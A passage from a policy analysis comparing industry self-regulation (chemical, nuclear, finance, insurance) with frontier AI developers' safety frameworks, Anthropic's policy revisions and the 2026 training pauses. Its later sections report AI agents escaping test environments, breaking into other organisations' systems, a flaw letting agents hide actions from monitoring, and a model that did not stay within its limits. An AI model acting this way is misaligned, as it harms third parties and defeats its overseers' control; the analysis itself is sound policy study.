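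The likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but the company still chose the goals. The American Chemistry Council's own figures look better. *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the more serious category of leaks, fires and similar events. Those figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the programme caused the fall.

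King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and an outside threat, such as government regulation. The nuclear industry had both.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission concluded that meeting federal safety rules was not enough. It urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

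INPO's inspectors visited each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. They judged plants against criteria broader and more demanding than the federal minimum. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), so plants can learn directly from people who run other plants.

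INPO has no legal power to fine a utility or close a plant, and it relies heavily on embarrassment. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, Claims Journal (2010) reported. In a closed session, they see every plant ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at the nuclear station and knew less about two of his coal units.

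Insurance adds a financial incentive. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has taken INPO's evaluations into account when setting premiums. Under mutual ownership, the owners of well-run plants help pay for damage at badly run ones, so they have another reason to care how their peers perform.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this self-regulation. It licenses every reactor, inspects plants itself and can fine a utility or shut a plant down. Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

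INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for utilities to be frank but leaves the public less informed. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The public could still learn about significant events because utilities also had to report them directly to the NRC, which made those reports public.

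### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. High output doesn't prove that a plant is safe, but frequent unplanned shutdowns often point to poor maintenance. Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits improvements in safety and reliability to INPO, the NRC and the utilities in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

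It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused because there is no group of non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave plant owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. Serious accidents are so rare that their absence provides little evidence for the effect of any one of these causes.

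GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. INPO's work therefore partly replaced the NRC's, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

### Why nuclear utilities had more reason to cooperate

A second bad accident at any plant could have led the government to close all of them, or the public to reject nuclear power. According to an account of INPO published by the NRC, the utilities recognised that each was affected by what the others did. Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but nobody was likely to close the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by improving public perception without solving the underlying problem.

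Utilities also risked little business by spending on safety. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. In the two-developer example, removing the lost sales would cut the cost of complying from 7 to 3. If the expected accident loss, L, were also 20, because an accident anywhere might end the business, a utility would comply as long as it was more than 15 percent confident that its rival would too.

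INPO has kept operating even though many reactors now sell power in competitive markets. But it had almost two decades to establish itself before that change, and the NRC regulated reactors throughout.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier developers have some reason to fear one another's accidents. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. That prospect would restrain developers less if customers and politicians blamed only the company responsible, because its careful rivals might then gain business from the accident.

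Competition looks like a much bigger obstacle to self-regulation in AI than it was in nuclear power, because the leading AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) borrows staff from its members, a practice that would also be awkward in AI because a developer would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

Frontier AI also lacks an equivalent of the NRC, since no American agency licenses frontier models or can withdraw permission to run them. SB 53 lets developers decide how demanding their safety frameworks are, much as Responsible Care let chemical companies choose their own goals.

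The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it, and a smaller group can monitor one another more easily. But inspectors also need to know what good performance looks like. Reactor operators had years of experience with fairly similar machines by 1979, while AI developers still disagree about which tests predict dangerous behaviour. A purely voluntary AI institute would probably resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

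After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission proposed a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling. The institute would supplement government oversight, and the commission also called for a new independent safety agency, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

### Giving an industry body legal power

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes creating the missing AI regulator on a model from American finance. Brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by industry fees. FINRA writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, inspects them and can fine or ban them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can reject its rules.

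In Thomas's version, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry body. The natural candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an existing voluntary group that included every major American frontier lab except xAI when he wrote. In Thomas's example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer.

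The body could update minor rules immediately, and the agency would then have a period to reverse them. Larger changes would first need approval and public comment. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement, developers could agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law. Antitrust law was one of the obstacles to discipline in Responsible Care.

This would be a mandate, even though the industry would write much of it. It would address the fear of moving first, at least among developers subject to American law. Whether it slowed the race would depend on the rules, since in Gan's model audits alone leave developers racing as fast as before. Thomas suggests the body could set minimum testing periods, which would affect speed.

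Developers might write weak rules or use them against competitors. Thomas replies that developers already influence policy through private lobbying, and that frontier models are so expensive that compliance costs would hardly deter a new entrant. The argument about cost is convincing, but established members could still write rules around their own methods. Devanney, a critic who blogs about nuclear power, similarly complains that the big utilities control INPO and that it has little reason to welcome new competition.

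FINRA is also an imperfect model because it has 3,000 member firms, none of which matters much individually, while an AI body might have a dozen powerful members, each with a seat on the board. Thomas would add independent directors and protection for whistleblowers, and he argues that a small industry is easier to watch. His plan still needs a government agency able to recognise a weak rule. He wants industry experts to write the rules partly because government struggles to hire people who understand frontier AI, but the agency approving those rules would need some of the same people. Thomas contrasts his plan with SB 813, a California bill under which a state commission would license independent organisations to verify AI companies that choose to take part.

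### Regulating through insurers

Insurers could also do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, calls this a "regulatory effect". Insurance improves safety only if this effect outweighs moral hazard, people's tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

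Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, but it can pay no more than $10 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, which makes it worth taking. The table shows how much the developer itself would save, assuming that premiums equal the insurer's expected payments.

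| Insurance | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Does it pay for the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion of cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| $100 billion of cover, with a lower premium for taking the precaution | $500 million | Yes |
| $500 million of cover, with a lower premium for taking the precaution | $52.5 million | No |

Insurance solves the problem only if the cover is large and the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, and both conditions are hard to arrange. Thomas notes that private insurers provide nuclear plants with policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. He adds that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to reduce their customers' risk. They have had more success recently, mostly by getting companies to adopt established practices such as prompt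 software updates. That experience offers limited help with a new model whose dangers nobody has measured.

Competition can also weaken insurers. Critics of the idea have documented cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers, much as developers might cut testing to win a market. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, that would deal only with catastrophic risks. He does not expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention, so his plan also depends on a legal mandate, which would require developers to buy insurance. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

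## AI developers' own safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

No industry body or insurer polices frontier AI developers, so the safety promises they have made since 2023 have depended mainly on their willingness to keep them. The most detailed promises are in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By early 2026 each company had reserved some freedom to do less if its rivals did less, and Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if it could not make a model safe. The frameworks still led to some safeguards that the companies might not otherwise have built.

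### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI, which 16 companies had accepted by the following summer. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

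Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no American law required the companies to keep their commitments. Several people told the news site that the commitments were still a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than legislators could pass a law, and policymakers could watch early versions of possible rules in use.

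The idea of a safety framework predates Seoul. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching it in 2023 with METR, the model-testing organisation. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026 twelve companies had one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

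### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of promises that if a model can do something dangerous, the developer will add a particular protection before going further. Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons are one example.

1. The developer sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon.
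2. It tests each new model against the threshold. Anthropic at first set a three-month interval for these tests, then extended it to six months because the short interval left teams little time to improve the tests.
3. It names the safeguards that a model over the threshold needs. Anthropic calls its set AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Separate AI models called classifiers screen users' questions and the main model's answers, and security controls make the weights harder to steal. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's network.
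4. It decides whether to proceed. Under the original policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop training or hold back the model if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its new model's risk was low, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then.

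Under a safety framework, the developer sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the policy. Even so, these frameworks are much more specific than the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes.

### The clauses about rivals

METR's 2023 proposal already addressed the fear of moving first. It allowed a cautious developer to continue its work if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, but only after trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

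Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception considerably. Under the revised policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

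OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

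In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer used them. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause at least starts from a high standard and lets the company depart from it after a rival has misbehaved. A company that waits to see whether others will adopt a safeguard may never adopt it. The 1935 Massachusetts clause would have had the same weakness if every state had copied it.

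### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic moved closer to Google DeepMind's approach in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. On its own, it would keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintain a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments". Protection against theft by well-resourced attackers, at a standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, became a recommendation to the industry.

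Anthropic also removed its general pledge to pause. The remaining commitment depends on its competitors and covers three situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
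| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that people worry about most, in which three developers are about equally advanced and only one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot have strong evidence that every competitor is safe, so neither of its promises to delay applies. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from delaying. The Massachusetts clause was easier to satisfy because it let some rivals hold out.

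The evidence requirement further narrows the promises. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and developers keep much of their work secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy can be enough to end mutual restraint.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

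Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.4, dated July 2026, the company wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. Because this only describes an attitude, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help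 from regulators.

Anthropic was predicting a situation that, according to its policy, "has not yet arisen". In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost. It dropped the pledge because it expected the next level to be far more expensive.

It had some grounds for this. RAND judged that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach the capabilities that called for defences against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to have those defences ready by then except to pause, possibly for years, or restrict the company's models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

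Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and competition was not his only reason. He also thinks the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

A developer that faces consequences for failing its own safety assessment has an incentive to pass, as does a factory that must close if it fails an inspection. The usual answer is to have someone else do the inspecting, so there is good reason to change who makes the judgment as well as the consequences. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. It promised an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on a highly capable model, and in April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit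 Trust, a body with a role in its governance, to request reviews in other cases. But few established organisations can do this work, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on most reports.

Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He allows that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure that everyone else would do the same. In the two-developer example, Anthropic would then be playing a Stag Hunt against at least one company that prefers to skip no matter what Anthropic does. Better promises from Anthropic cannot change such a rival's choice, but a fine could if the rival is within the law's reach.

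### The critics' reply

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once promised to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he objects that people had relied on it. He quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold where Anthropic committed itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them.

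Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that this right had made the pledge meaningless from the start. In the critic's view, a pause had always depended on whether management wanted one, because management could change the rule whenever it disagreed with the result.

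The loss of trust affects more than Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic had made the strongest pledge of any developer, and it withdrew that pledge before any rival tested it. If the industry's problem is a lack of trust, developers now have less reason to trust one another. But if Anthropic was never going to pause, rivals and legislators who believed the pledge were relying on a false assumption, and they can plan better without it.

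Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but later accepted it. They reason that Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, invoke its exception and argue that it was adding little to a risk others were already creating, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk.

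They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a costly signal that a leading developer thought the danger was serious, and it might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report in which the developer calls the danger unacceptable but justifies release anyway would not have the same effect. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks that as long as the evidence neither proves nor rules out a danger, outsiders would mostly see a company that paused as raising a false alarm. Neither side has a comparable case to support its prediction.

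Two of Williams and Freund's other criticisms are harder to answer. They argue that Anthropic could have made some inexpensive promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They also argue that if competition is really the obstacle, the company should be pressing harder for regulation than it has been.

### How well companies kept their promises

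The most systematic evidence concerns the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only 52 percent. The average for securing model weights was 17 percent.

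The security score probably understates the companies' actual security, because the rubric could credit only what they made public and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The low score is still informative, since outsiders cannot rely on a promise they cannot check. All 16 companies accepted the same commitments, but the best of them scored far above the average, which suggests that a shared pledge without penalties leaves each company to decide how much of it to carry out.

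The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has experts grade developers on practices including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI Ds. Because the grades measure safety practice in general, a company that had promised little could keep every promise and still score badly.

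There is less evidence on whether developers follow their own frameworks, and much of it comes from the developers. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year. One round of tests was three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, which can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged, without any outside check, that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it responded partly by making the rules more flexible.

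### Did all three leading developers retreat?

Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over about two years. This claim is the group's main evidence that the government should set the standards, but its paper gives no example for any of the three.

The claim is true of Anthropic, even allowing for the exceptions in its earlier policies. Karnofsky himself says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from implied promises to pause.

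The claim is partly true for OpenAI. The April 2025 clause weakened the company's written commitment by allowing it to lower safeguards under certain conditions. Those conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's 2024 version, and the clause is not evidence that OpenAI has ever lowered its safeguards under it.

The case against Google DeepMind is the weakest of the three. The company made its framework more conditional in 2025, but it had presented the first version as exploratory. Critics also point to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to the public in March 2025, several weeks before it published the model card describing its safety tests. Google called the early release experimental, which looks like a way around a commitment to report on new models, though the delay was short.

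The claim holds if "worked around" covers a late document and an unused exception, but it does not show that all three companies have removed protections from their products. Bores goes further, asserting that developers undercut each other on safety to ship faster. The framework revisions show companies preparing for that possibility, which is weaker evidence than an example of a company doing it.

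### Was competition the reason?

Developers have revised their frameworks for several reasons, and competition explains some of the revisions much better than others.

Anthropic's policy offers an unusual way to isolate the effect of competition on its pause pledge. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors are careful. It withdrew the promise only for cases where a careless rival is close, so on paper competition accounts for the whole difference. The policy shows what Anthropic was willing to write down, but the company might behave differently if it had a clear lead.

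The difficulty of measuring risk explains many of the changes to thresholds better than competition does. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with real participants could give a better answer, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This problem is partly a result of competition, since a developer with no rivals could wait for the trial.

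The threshold for AI that automates AI research has been even harder to define. Under one version, a model would reach it by being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one. By July it had revised the higher one twice and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

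The change spared Anthropic less work than its timing suggests. The timing looks suspicious because crossing the old line would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, on the same day as its announcement. The change did remove a standard outsiders could have used to judge the next model.

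A smaller change is harder to defend on grounds of measurement. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing model weights. Anthropic said that a few dishonest insiders added little to the risk from weapons, since the greater danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That is plausible. Karnofsky adds that protection against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. A deadline set by a model launch is a form of commercial pressure, even if no particular rival imposed it.

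Some revisions look like improvements. Risk Reports cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, which can do damage before they are released. Anthropic also has to explain in these reports why it decided to go ahead. Allowing more time between tests loosens a rule, but it may produce better tests. Still, most of the improvements add disclosure, while most of the losses concern duties to stop.

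### What the voluntary commitments achieved

The clearest success is the system that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) without something like its framework. Anthropic's researchers prioritized better classifiers largely because they were under pressure to meet ASL-3. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply on every relevant conversation, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and companies that sold access to Claude had to install the same protections. Because the goal was public and had the leadership's support, it was harder for any one team to put off its part of the work.

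His account is first-hand but not impartial, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from dull, general security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

Other companies copied parts of the approach, and some introduced classifiers for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union used the frameworks as a model for laws that now make such documents compulsory. To this extent, Anthropic's policy started the "race to the top" that the company had hoped for.

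Copying worked best when the safeguard was affordable. The classifiers inconvenienced some customers, but Anthropic kept growing. Nobody copied a costly duty to stop, and Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly paused some work in the summer of 2026 after security incidents. This fits the first of the five conditions. Developers took voluntary standards only as far as they could bear the cost of moving first, and rewrote them when they expected that cost to rise.

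Karnofsky now sees the frameworks mainly as a way to prepare for regulation. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. A developer that adopts a safeguard early therefore has some influence over later law, even if its competitors ignore the safeguard at first. It also means that legislators who follow the industry's example will mandate publishing frameworks and screening for weapons long before they mandate pausing.

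## The training pauses and the White House accord of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work although no law required it, which partly tested Karnofsky's doubt about unilateral slowdowns. Most of the pauses were short, and OpenAI resumed training after fixing the faults it found. Attempts to slow down jointly made less progress, partly because antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a pace. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for safety controls and outside audits but has no penalties.

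### What the companies stopped

The pauses followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Much of the work the companies stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
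|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Nearly all training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as reported on 28 September |
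| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests run with outside parties, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work that month. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

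The September pause was broader, with OpenAI stopping work on all its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

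OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume. On 22 October METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported several further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

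The training pauses left OpenAI's existing products on the market, but the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to sell. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### What the pauses cost

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced its new frontier model on 30 September, the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Both models must have been in development for much longer than the pause lasted, so their timing is not evidence that either company sped up to exploit it.

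OpenAI's reported revenue rose despite the pauses. In mid-August, the Business Times put it at more than $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A rise of about 75 percent in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two outlets may have been counting different things. The comparable figure for Anthropic, more than $65 billion, dates from the end of July, before OpenAI announced either pause.

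Even accurate figures could not isolate the effect of the pauses. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses, and a successful launch could hide a large loss. Customers pay for models that a company finished months earlier, so any loss from a training pause would show up later. Anthropic was also holding back some of its own work in August, so OpenAI would have lost less from its first pause than if it had paused alone.

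The loss was probably small, judging by Gan's assumption that a year's lead multiplies the odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If OpenAI had started level with its rival and lost 25 days (two weeks and then 11 days), its chance of winning would have fallen from 50 percent to about 48 percent. The actual drop was probably smaller, because the first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. A year's pause would have cut the chance from 50 percent to about 29 percent. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would accept the longer delays that the formal models consider.

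### Why they paused

There is good evidence that the companies paused because they thought it was unsafe to continue. OpenAI's agents found real ways out during the September pause, and a company that only wanted good publicity would not have needed to look so hard for them.

Liability also gives companies a reason to pause. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each might have grounds for a claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that kept running agents it knew could escape would find it hard to argue later that it had taken reasonable care.

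Reputation mattered too, since both companies may soon sell shares to the public. Another break-in could frighten investors, but so could a long halt in development. A company concerned about its reputation would therefore have reason to prefer a short pause that ended with a visible repair. Fear of new regulation seems a weaker explanation because President Trump had rejected calls for sweeping legislation, although a company might still have worried about Congress.

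All four motives predict roughly what happened, a short stop after an embarrassing failure. The third of the five conditions is who gets the benefit, and here OpenAI had its own reasons to act, because an escaped agent harms the developer as well as its victims. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of a safety judgment, because the company acted on its own test results before customers had the model. But releasing a model that had failed those tests would also have been a serious legal risk.

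### The proposal to slow down together

Over the summer, employees of the frontier labs had called for a joint slowdown in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the letter's title as his goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the summer's incidents showed that companies did not fully control the models they already had. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

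Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
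3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

The order makes sense, because a later agreement on speed could rely on the evaluators to catch cheating, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also praised the essay but then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker idea, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were mostly running an unreleased model.

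Meta disagreed more openly. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In effect, he argued that each company can be trusted to stop when it needs to. The delay partly supports him, but stopping for its own faults does not show that a company would stop for a danger that mostly threatens other people.

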